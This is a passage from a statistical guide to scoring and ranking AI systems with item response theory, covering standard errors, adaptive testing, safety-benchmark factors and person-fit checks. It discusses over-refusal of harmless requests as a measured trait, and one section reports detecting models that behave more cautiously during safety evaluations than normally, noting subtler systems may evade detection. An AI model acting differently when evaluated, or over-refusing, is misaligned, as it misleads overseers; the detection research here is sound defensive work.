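The shift in ability that Takayama and Shimizu found between two leaderboards looks like a milder version of this. Their data covered 6,465 systems with probabilities, 57 with binary answers and 22 with both. For the 22 systems with both, the binary answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Replacing the probabilities with the most probable option brought average accuracy much closer to that of the binary answers, so the type of response explains a substantial part of the gap. Differences in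 prompts and versions may explain some of the rest. For a panel that mixes both types, converting all probabilities to choices loses precision but makes the comparison fairer.

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, and systems that reason before answering have no single next-token probability for the answer. Making them answer without reasoning would measure a different configuration. The researcher can instead ask each probe several times in separate sessions, with random sampling on, and use the share of answers coded 1, although this adds no respondents to the panel.

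## Putting an interval around a score and deciding how many probes to ask

A score of 0.8 means little until we know whether 0.3 or 1.3 would fit the answers nearly as well. The standard error describes that range, and we can calculate it from the same equation that produces the score.

### How far a score can be off by chance

The maximum-likelihood position is the θ at which the weighted count of 1s, Σ ay, equals its expected value, Σ aP, with P = σ(a(θ − b)). Each answer has a variance of P(1 − P), so if the answers are independent, the variance of the weighted count is

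I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

Statisticians call this sum the Fisher information. It is also the slope of the expected count, because the derivative of aP with respect to θ is a²P(1 − P). A typical chance deviation of √I in the count therefore moves the estimated position by about √I divided by I:

SE = 1/√I(θ)

Suppose a test has 40 probes, each with discrimination a = 1.5. If they are all located at the system's position, P is 0.5 and each probe contributes 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 to the information. The total is 22.5, so the standard error is 1/√22.5 = 0.21 and a 95% interval is the estimate ± 0.41 (1.96 standard errors). If the probes are all two units below the system, P is 0.953 and each contributes only 0.102, because almost every answer is predictable in advance. The standard error rises to 0.50.

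Turning the formula round gives the number of probes needed for a target error.

| Target SE | a = 1, at the system's position | a = 1.5, at the system's position | a = 1, two units away | a = 1.5, two units away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 20 | 106 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 45 | 239 | 246 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 178 | 953 | 984 |

Halving the error in a score takes four times as many probes, a rate that Takayama and Shimizu confirmed in simulations. Sharp probes, which have steep response curves, cut the number needed by more than half when they are placed near the score being measured. Two units away from that score they have no advantage, because their curves have already flattened out.

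A system with its sampling randomness turned off may give the same 40 answers every time. Its standard error is still 0.21, because the standard error measures how much the score would vary across other sets of 40 probes with the same a and b.

### Priors and systems that always give the same answer

If a system says yes to all 40 probes, its position has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood, σ(1.5θ)⁴⁰ when b = 0, keeps rising with θ. The answers give only a lower limit. A system at θ = 1.70 would say yes to all 40 just 5% of the time, so the position is probably higher than that.

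A prior makes the score finite. The logarithm of a standard normal prior is −θ²/2 plus a constant, which adds exactly 1 to the information, so the standard error becomes about 1/√(I + 1). For the 40 well-placed probes, this lowers the standard error only from 0.211 to 0.206. For probes two units away, it lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.44 and also pulls the score towards zero, so a system with 38 yes answers out of 40 scores 1.65 instead of 1.96.

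If all 40 answers are yes, the most probable position is 2.18. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it to 2.93. Since the estimate depends largely on the prior, it's more honest to report the lower limit.

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution for θ, so θ lies inside it with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. For the system with 40 yes answers, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.4. It extends further above the peak than below, which a single plus-or-minus figure would not show. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The two intervals nearly coincide when there are plenty of informative answers.

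Scores near the ceiling need this kind of caution. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a 2PL to the answers of 77 language models to 1,000 adversarial prompts. Sixty-seven of the models answered safely more than 95% of the time, and the 2PL spread them from θ = 1.19 to θ = 6.06. The paper presents this spread as extra resolution among the safest models. The gap between a model with 95.7% safe answers and one with 99.9% is real, since they differ by 42 answers. But at the very top, the order depends on single answers. If every prompt had a = 1 and b = 0, going from two unsafe answers to one would raise θ by 0.69, and the new estimate would have a standard error of 1.0. *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis* suggests, as a rule of thumb for ordinary tests, that data can't distinguish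 between positions above about +4, or between positions below about −4.

### Comparing and ranking systems

Suppose two systems score 0 and 0.7, each with a standard error of 0.21. Their 95% intervals overlap between 0.29 and 0.41, and a reader who looks only at the bars might call it a tie. The question is whether the difference could be zero, and the standard error of a difference is √(0.21² + 0.21²) = 0.30, not 0.42. The interval for the difference runs from 0.12 to 1.28, which excludes zero. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, turn this into a probability that system i is above system j:

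P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ)/√(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Here it gives 99%. The same reasoning helps with planning. For an 80% chance of separating two systems that are half a unit apart, each must answer about 112 well-placed probes with a = 1.5.

The formula treats the two errors as independent. If the estimated locations of the shared probes are all 0.1 too high, both scores rise by 0.1 and the difference is unaffected, so the formula can overstate the uncertainty in the difference. With Monte Carlo sampling, the researcher can calculate the share of draws in which one system scores higher than the other, which takes shared errors into account.

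*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends reporting these pairwise probabilities when systems are nearly tied, or ranking systems by the lower end of their intervals. Ranking by the lower end makes sense for a capability, because it avoids rewarding luck, but it has no clear meaning for refusal strictness or risk aversion, where neither direction is the safe one to err in.

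Ranking 30 systems involves 435 pairwise comparisons, and if all 30 were identical, a 5% test would still declare about 22 of the pairs different. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test each system against every other, correct for the number of tests, and count how many systems are clearly above or below each one. If four of the 30 systems are clearly above a given system and 20 are clearly below, its rank is between 5th and 10th. In their simulations, when some systems were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for intervals made by resampling the data and recording how far each rank moves.

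The interval's width also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models on 57 subjects of MMLU. When they treated each answer as an independent observation, every model had one definite rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis supports claims about those exact questions, and the second supports claims about new subjects of the same kind. They also suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and disregarding any smaller difference, however certain it is.

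### Uncertainty in the probes

These calculations all treat a and b as known, but both are estimated from a panel. Errors in the locations b mostly average out if they are independent. With a standard error of 0.4 per location, typical of a panel of 30, they add about 0.4/√40 = 0.06 to the error of a score from 40 probes. Errors in the discriminations a matter more, because information depends on a². Overestimating a by 20% inflates the information of a well-placed probe by 44% and makes the standard error 17% too small.

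To include this uncertainty, the researcher can score the system many times, each time with a different plausible set of probe parameters drawn from their posterior. The total variance is then

Var(θ) = average of the variances within each set + variance of the scores between sets

If the standard error within each set is 0.21 and the scores differ between sets with a standard deviation of 0.15, the full standard error is √(0.044 + 0.023) = 0.26. The 95% interval widens from ±0.41 to ±0.51.

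Treating the estimated probe parameters as known can be harmless in large data sets. *Marginal maximum likelihood estimation and asymptotic theory for latent variable models* (2026) proves that posteriors computed this way become normal and give valid intervals as the data grow. But in simulations with 400 to 1,000 respondents and at least 200 questions, Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true trait values only about 80% of the time. Their data had several traits, and the intervals left out variance that came from fixing some discriminations in advance to set the scales. By their formulas, a single trait standardised on a large panel needs no correction for this. A panel of 30 is too small to rely on either result, so its intervals should include the uncertainty about the probe parameters.

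Neural estimators often give no interval. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds one to the pseudo-Siamese network of Zhou and colleagues after training. It uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior of the network's weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The variance comes from the curvature of the fit, so a weight gets a small variance if changing it slightly would make the predictions much worse. Mandujano Reyes applies this only to the last layer of each branch, which turns learned features into θ or into the probe's parameters. The method calculates uncertainty for θ and for the probes separately, holding the other fixed each time, so the intervals for θ still omit the uncertainty about the probes.

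The test data covered 12 language models and 29,309 questions. Mandujano Reyes withheld 5,000 answers and measured the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of a correct answer and the share that were correct. The gap was 0.05 to 0.07 when only θ varied and about 0.08 when only the location varied. When location and discrimination varied together, the gap was 0.18 to 0.26, and ten times as much data didn't reduce it. The final version therefore keeps each discrimination at a single value.

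The paper calls this check "held-out predictive coverage", but it tests predictions of single answers. Coverage of an interval for θ is the share of intervals that contain the true θ, and measuring it takes simulated systems whose positions are known. Good predictions of answers don't guarantee good intervals. Only two of the 66 pairs of models were separated with 95% probability, although the estimated positions ran from −7.43 to 6.78. When two systems have each answered 20,000 questions, a gap of one percentage point in accuracy is about two standard errors. Mandujano Reyes concludes that most models on the leaderboard are statistically indistinguishable, but with so many answers and such a wide spread, it's more likely that the approximation makes the intervals far too wide.

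### Letting the answers choose the next probe

A fixed questionnaire spends many probes on answers that are nearly certain. An adaptive test avoids this by repeating a short loop:

1. Estimate θ from the answers so far.
2. Calculate a²P(1 − P) at that θ for every unused probe.
3. Ask the probe with the highest value.
4. Stop when the standard error reaches the target.

A probe gives the most information, a²/4, when its location b equals the system's position θ. An adaptive test therefore tends to choose probes with high discrimination a and a location near θ. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this method to follow language models during training. On MMLU, it gave less erratic progress curves than a random sample with fifty times as many questions.

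In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built ATLAS, the largest test so far, from public leaderboard results for more than 3,000 language models. They first removed questions that almost every model answered correctly or that hardly related to the total score. They then fitted the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, to 90% of the models and simulated adaptive tests on the other 10%. Each test began near θ = 0 and picked each question at random from the five most informative, so that the same few didn't appear every time. It stopped when the standard error reached a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

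The table shows the results for a target of 0.1. The error is the mean absolute distance from the position a model got on the whole question bank.

| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions asked (average) | Error in θ | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
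| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |

The ATLAS tests skipped 89% to 99% of the questions and estimated θ at least as accurately as 100 random questions did. The gain is smaller when the goal is to estimate the percentage correct. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the ATLAS estimate of that percentage was off by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for 100 random questions.

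The errors in θ are also a check on the stopping rule. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 implies a mean absolute error of about 0.08. The mean absolute error was close to this or smaller on TruthfulQA and ARC, but nearly twice as large on the other three benchmarks. Some models may have reached the 500-question limit before their standard error fell to 0.1. The whole-bank positions also came from a slightly different scoring method, which could have added to the difference. Or the reported standard errors may be too small.

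Adaptive tests are prone to problems from errors in the estimates of a and b, because they favour probes with overestimated discriminations. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated this with a bank of 300 questions and tests of 20 to 40. When only 100 respondents per question were used for calibration, ignoring the errors biased extreme scores by up to 40% of a standard deviation. A test that stops at a target precision would also stop too early. A fully Bayesian version, which averages over plausible values of a and b when choosing questions and when scoring, removed up to 84% of the bias. Part of that improvement may come from the priors used in its calibration, which the standard version lacked.

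Panels of AI systems are often smaller still. Mandujano Reyes used data on 12 models to estimate each question's information and picked the 200 questions with the highest estimates. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.64 with the ranking from all questions, compared with 0.96 for 200 random questions. The selection was the same for all models, unlike in an adaptive test, but it relied on the same kind of estimate.

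The parameters can also be wrong for newer systems. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Withholding the whole Mixtral family from calibration raised it only to 0.091.

If the probes measure more than one trait, adaptive selection can also make scores hard to compare, because different systems may get different mixes of topics. Suppose a system is strict about tools (θ = 1) and lenient about fiction (θ = −1). On 40 Rasch probes with b = 0, it would score about 0.47 if 30 concerned tools and 10 concerned fiction, and about −0.47 if those numbers were swapped. A fixed questionnaire avoids this problem by giving every system the same mix. Adaptive selection can also undo balanced keying by choosing mostly forward-keyed probes for one system and mostly reverse-keyed ones for another. Quotas for each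 topic and keying direction prevent both problems, but they mean asking some less informative probes.

Adaptive testing is more worthwhile when many systems remain to be tested, because a panel must first answer the whole bank to calibrate it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks may have no calibrated bank. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method makes up for the effort of calibration after roughly 70 evaluations on a dataset. After calibration, their adaptive ranker needed only 2% of the questions per new model. It stops when it has separated neighbouring systems in the ranking, rather than at a fixed standard error, and reports the pairs it cannot separate as ties. It was right about 99% of the pairs it ordered, but it called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% on the full data. For a panel of 30 systems and 200 probes, asking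 everything takes 6,000 answers, and a fixed questionnaire is usually the better choice.

### Errors that more probes don't reduce

The standard error covers only chance variation in the answers, assuming the model is right. Fitting a rising curve to probes whose response curves are actually peaked can put an extreme system in the middle with a narrow interval. If the 40 probes are really 20 pairs of near-duplicates, the true standard error is 0.30, not 0.21. The interval also leaves out how the answers would change if the probes were worded differently. A judge that mistakes disclaimers for refusals shifts the score without widening the interval.

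If such faults shift a score by s, the typical total error is √(SE² + s²). With s = 0.3 and well-placed probes at a = 1.5, the total error is 0.37 for 40 probes, 0.33 for 100 and 0.31 for 400. Once there are 100 probes, checking the judge's codes or rewording existing probes is likely to improve the score more than adding 300 more.

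## Checking whether one trait is enough

Scores and their standard errors depend on the assumption that the probes measure a single trait. Suppose a researcher gives a system points for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous, then averages the two scores. A system that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing would both score 50%. Adding more probes of both kinds would make that score more precise, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

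Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove a limit on averages of this kind. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, then for any positive weights, the average's correlation with at least one of them is no higher than

√((1 + ρ)/2)

For ρ = 0.9 the limit is 0.97, so averaging loses little information. But when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared scores for refusing harmful requests with scores for answering harmless ones, they found correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. These correspond to limits of 0.34 to 0.41, so the average poorly reflects at least one of the two scores.

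Reversing the scoring of the harmless probes, so that a refusal always counts as 1, keeps the probes from cancelling each other out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on a composite of three refusal benchmarks, one of which had counted a refusal as 0. The rank correlation between a 25-probe adaptive test and the full composite rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed composite is a good measure of refusal strictness but not of safety, because a system can now raise its score by refusing harmless requests.

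Reversal doesn't help when the two traits are unrelated. The score then blends the system's positions on the two traits, weighted by the number of probes on each. This is why, in the adaptive-testing example, the system that was strict about tools but lenient about fiction could score either 0.47 or −0.47.

### The 2PL with two traits

The multidimensional 2PL gives each system a position on every trait and each probe a discrimination for every trait:

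P(1) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

With one trait, the intercept d equals −ab. Suppose θ₁ is strictness about tools and θ₂ is strictness about fiction, and that a request for a murder scene has a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1.5 and d = 0. A system at (1, −1) refuses it with probability 0.27, and a system at (−1, 1) refuses it with probability 0.73. For a lock-picking request with a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, these probabilities are swapped. A single score would place both systems at the average, the same as a system that is average on both traits.

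*Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), a study of a physics test, calls this the compensatory model, because a high position on one trait can make up for a low position on the other. That is sometimes the wrong assumption. To refuse a dangerous request, a system may need both to recognise the danger and to be inclined to refuse. A noncompensatory model multiplies two curves:

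P(1) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) · σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

Under the noncompensatory model, with both discriminations at 1 and both locations at 0, a very cautious system (+2) that rarely recognises danger (−2) refuses with probability 0.10. Under the compensatory model with d = 0, the probability is 0.50. But the noncompensatory model needs a separate location for each trait. It did not converge in the physics study, and is unlikely to converge with a panel of a few dozen AI systems.

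Even in the compensatory model, different sets of traits can fit the answers equally well. As *Item Response Theory* explains, an analyst can rotate the positions and the discriminations together without changing the probability of any answer. For example, the system at (1, −1) could equally be described as having an overall strictness of 0 and a position of 1.41 on a second trait, "stricter about tools than about fiction". Researchers can choose the traits in advance by specifying which probes measure which trait. Otherwise, they use a program to search for the rotation that is easiest to interpret, usually one where each probe depends mainly on one trait.

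### Counting the traits

An analyst can begin with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one direction, and they add up to the number of scores. If every pair of eight scores correlates at 0.5, one eigenvalue is 4.5 and the other seven are 0.5. If the scores form two groups of four, with correlations of 0.5 within groups and 0 between them, two eigenvalues are 2.5 and the other six are 0.5.

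Chance also produces large eigenvalues. For eight unrelated scores, the largest is typically about 1.4 with 134 systems and about 1.8 with 30. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this by generating many random, uncorrelated datasets of the same size as the real one. The analyst keeps a factor (a trait inferred from correlations) only if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

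With yes/no answers, the number of factors found can depend on how the analyst generates the random comparison data. *Searching for G* reanalysed a reasoning test taken by people and found that comparison with random normal data suggested five factors, while comparison with reshuffled versions of the real answers suggested two. Weak probes can also make the count less reliable. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* reports simulations with 100 respondents and nearly unrelated factors, in which one version of parallel analysis found the right number of factors 98% of the time when the probes were closely tied to their factors and 13% of the time when the ties were weak.

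Sha and Zhao use a quicker measure, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when a single direction holds all the variance, but it also counts noise, so it gives 4.6 instead of 2 for the example with two groups. It gave 29 for the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, but only eight directions exceeded what shuffled data produced. When they split the systems into random halves, only the first direction was clearly the same in both, and the second was borderline. A large count from raw yes/no data is therefore at best an upper limit.

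Fit indices show how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. Two common ones are

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

where χ² measures the total misfit, df is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters, and N is the number of systems. The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which all the scores are unrelated, and negative differences count as zero. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95 are good.

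Adding traits to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data it was fitted to. So the next check is to fit the model on some of the systems and calculate how probable it makes the other systems' answers. If an extra trait hardly raises that probability, it probably describes quirks of the systems used for fitting.

The last step is to look at the loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark or probe depends on each factor, and decide what the factors mean. This takes judgement, because a factor can arise from anything its benchmarks or probes share, including their format or the judge that scores them.

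### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took all these steps with their 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They removed probes that every model answered alike or that had no valid scores, which left 5,067 of 5,255. They then fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave each model eight positions, and analysed the correlations between these positions across the 134 models with a valid score on every probe.

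| Benchmark | Probes | What earns a 1 | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
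| TruthfulQA | 817 | Truthful answers | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing harmful requests | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling health requests safely | Matching of set phrases | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' positions and fitted badly. Its RMSEA of 0.32 corresponds to a χ² of about 290, compared with an expected value of 20 if one factor were enough. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three.

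The refusal factor has the clearest support. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so they rank the models in much the same order. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. An average over all eight benchmarks therefore counts refusal several times, partly cancels it with OR-Bench-Hard, and mixes in truthfulness.

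The evidence for a third factor is weaker. Eight scores give only 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. A fourth factor would leave two. The third factor is based mainly on the 0.58 correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. RMSEA did not meet the conventional standard with any number of factors tried.

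One version of parallel analysis gave three factors, and another, which uses the plain correlation matrix, gave two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the plain version tends to keep too few factors. But *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* cites simulations with ordered categorical answers in which the plain version was more accurate than one adapted to factor analysis. The two-factor result is therefore hard to dismiss.

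They also fitted the multidimensional 2PL directly to the individual answers and tested it on models left out of the fitting. Dividing their log-likelihoods by the number of answers and exponentiating gives the geometric mean probability that each version assigned to the answers given.

| Traits | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Typical probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 66.0% |
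| 2 | −266,803 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 68.4% |

Adding a second trait helps the most. Each further trait helps less but still helps, so this test gives no particular reason to stop at three. The Bayesian information criterion was best with two traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two, which seems right.

The names of the factors are less certain than their number. In an online summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they "eyeballed" the names carefully but that the names need more validation. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, like HarmBench, so it's unclear why it should measure "contextual harm". Based on the table, the factors may instead reflect the type of judge. Language models scored all four refusal benchmarks, a search for set phrases scored the two in the third group (AdvBench and Health-ORSC),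 and other automatic scorers handled the two truthfulness benchmarks. If a model phrases its refusals unusually, the phrase search may miss them in both benchmarks, which would make the two scores correlate. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would show how much of the third factor comes from the scoring.

The benchmarks are also less separate than they appear in the table. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. The two factors are nearly unrelated, so this correlation would be close to zero if each benchmark depended only on its own factor. At least one of the benchmarks must therefore depend on something else too.

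Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then built a 25-probe test for each factor and tried it on models they had not used to choose the probes.

| Test | Typical error, chosen probes | Typical error, random probes | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

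The three tests use 75 probes, under 2% of the total. Choosing the probes helps most with the ranking on truthfulness and hardly matters for contextual harm. Spreading the same number of probes over one test for all the benchmarks lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60, so it is better to decide on the traits before shortening a test. These figures measure how well a short test reproduces the long one, so any fault in the long test carries over to the short one.

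### Capability benchmarks and the general factor

In capability tests, the first factor usually explains more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks, and parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Studies differ on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance and an earlier one, with 29 models, that settled on three factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) chose four factors.

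*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison. It tested six structures on repeated samples of questions, using more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It compared their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
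|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA but one of the worst AUCs, which is why it's risky to rely on fit indices alone. AUC has a blind spot too. The unrelated factors predict single answers very well although they ignore every correlation between benchmarks, presumably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough for that task. Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure with a general factor and unrelated benchmark factors, known as a bifactor model, which does well on both measures:

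P(1) = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

Here g is the general ability, sₖ is what is specific to benchmark k, and b is an intercept with its sign reversed.

Even this structure had a median CFI of only 0.80. Hardy and colleagues argue that the usual cut-offs come from much smaller studies and can penalise trivial misfit in a large one. But when they randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, flexible structures also fitted well, so the benchmark names explain only part of the pattern. In all six structures, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the traits could explain.

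The general ability rose steadily with model size, while most of the specific factors hardly changed. Some training choices moved specific factors in opposite directions. For example, entries with a chat template, which formats the input as a conversation, scored higher on the instruction-following factor and lower on the multi-step reasoning factor, although the second effect was less reliable. Differences between submitters explained about 9% of the variance in scores, and differences in architecture explained 4%.

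Ranking the entries by general ability instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar order overall (correlation 0.86), but only one entry in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues think this shows that the top places depend heavily on noise. It could also mean that the general-ability estimates are noisy, since small errors easily reorder entries that are close together. Deciding which ranking is better would require evidence from outside the benchmarks.

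The number of traits needed also depends on which models are tested. On the same leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64 among 188 well-known models but at about +0.5 among all 4,576. When a panel includes both very small and very large models, size improves most capabilities together, which pushes the scores towards a single factor. A researcher who wants to compare systems of similar size should therefore check how many traits are needed on a panel of such systems.

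Checks for a second trait often miss it when the panel of models is small. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 language models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. They simulated panels of the same size to see how reliably their four checks could detect more than one trait. When the abilities behind different subject groups correlated at 0.8, the best check detected more than one trait in 79% of simulations. At 0.9, it did so in only about a third.

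On the real answers, three of the four checks were consistent with a single ability. The fourth check was the median correlation between models' accuracy in different subjects. It was 0.43, and only 0.6% of the single-ability simulations gave a value that low. Multiplying by four to allow for the number of checks raises this to 2.4%, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one ability dominates but that rankings shift somewhat between subjects.

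An earlier version by Sharma and colleagues relied on a different statistic, which put a general factor's share of the common variance at 99.8%. They calculated it from the loadings of a one-factor model, so it could not reveal a second factor. With 428 questions, the statistic would reach 99% even if every loading were only 0.5.

### When one system doesn't fit

One trait may describe the panel well and still be wrong for a particular system. Person-fit statistics test this by asking how probable a system's answers are, given its own score. The best known is l_z, which Drasgow and colleagues introduced in 1985. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes it in a form equivalent to

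l_z = Σ (y − P)w / √(Σ P(1 − P)w²), where w = ln(P/(1 − P))

A strongly negative l_z means that the system gave many answers that were improbable at its estimated θ. Suppose five Rasch probes have b = −2 and five have b = 2, and a system answers 1 on five of the ten, so its estimated θ is 0. If all five 1s are on the probes with b = −2, l_z is 1.16. If three are on those probes and two are on the probes with b = 2, l_z is −2.74, although the total and the estimated θ are the same.

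Analysts often compare l_z with a standard normal distribution, but this is only right, even for long tests, if they know the true θ. Estimating θ from the same answers makes l_z vary less. Sinharay gives a simple derivation of the correction, which replaces the variance under the root by

Σ P(1 − P)w² − (Σ P′w)² / I(θ)

where P′ is the slope of the curve and I(θ) is the information. In the example above, the second term is zero. If the probes are instead at b = −2 and b = −1, the standard deviation of l_z for a system at θ = 0 is only about a third of the usual value. An l_z of −1 is then already three standard deviations below average, and the ordinary cut-off of −1.64 would miss it.

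Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the cut-off from real data, at −0.87, the value below which 10% of 171 ordinary models fell. They then tested whether it could detect models that act more cautiously in a safety evaluation than they normally would. It flagged 93% of 61 runs in which the model changed its behaviour on only some of the probes, but only 35% of 31 runs in which the change was uniform across probes. A uniform change mostly looks like an ordinary model at a different trait level. Comparing the new score with an earlier one caught 84% of the uniform cases, but an auditor needs a trustworthy earlier score to do this.

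Because the false-positive rate is 10%, a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that a system changes its behaviour selectively during an evaluation. If one system in 100 does this, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that systems able to vary their answers more cleverly might be harder to detect.

According to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, the statistic is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to respondents who keep giving the same answer, so a separate check for yes-saying is still needed. It may also flag weak systems more often. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* found more improbable patterns among low-ability language models on medical benchmarks, perhaps because a 2PL doesn't allow for guessing, so lucky guesses on hard questions look improbable.

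A low l_z can have several causes, so the next step is to read the answers that contributed most to it. If those answers are about the same subject and several other systems show the same pattern, a second trait is the most likely explanation. If only one system shows it, the researcher should first check the judge's codes and then repeat the probes, in case the provider changed the system during the test.

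## Checking whether the probes are independent

Even when a single trait is enough, two probes can have more in common than the trait. They may come from the same template or source text, or simply ask the same thing twice. The model doesn't allow for this, because it multiplies the probabilities of single answers:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = Π P(yⱼ | θ)

Suppose a system refuses each of two requests with probability 0.6. If the refusals were independent, the probability that it refuses both would be 0.36. If the second request only rewords the first, the real probability is close to 0.6.

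A high correlation between two probes is not in itself a sign of trouble, since strict systems tend to refuse both requests and lenient systems neither. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, split the covariance of two answers into two parts:

Cov(yⱼ, yₖ) = Cov(Pⱼ, Pₖ) + E[Cov(yⱼ, yₖ | θ)]

Part of the covariance between two probes comes from differences in θ between systems. The rest is the covariance among systems with the same θ, and local independence means that this is zero for every pair of probes. Truong and colleagues use this result to find faulty benchmark questions, which often have unusually low or negative correlations with the other questions. Their check won't find redundant questions, because duplication raises correlations.

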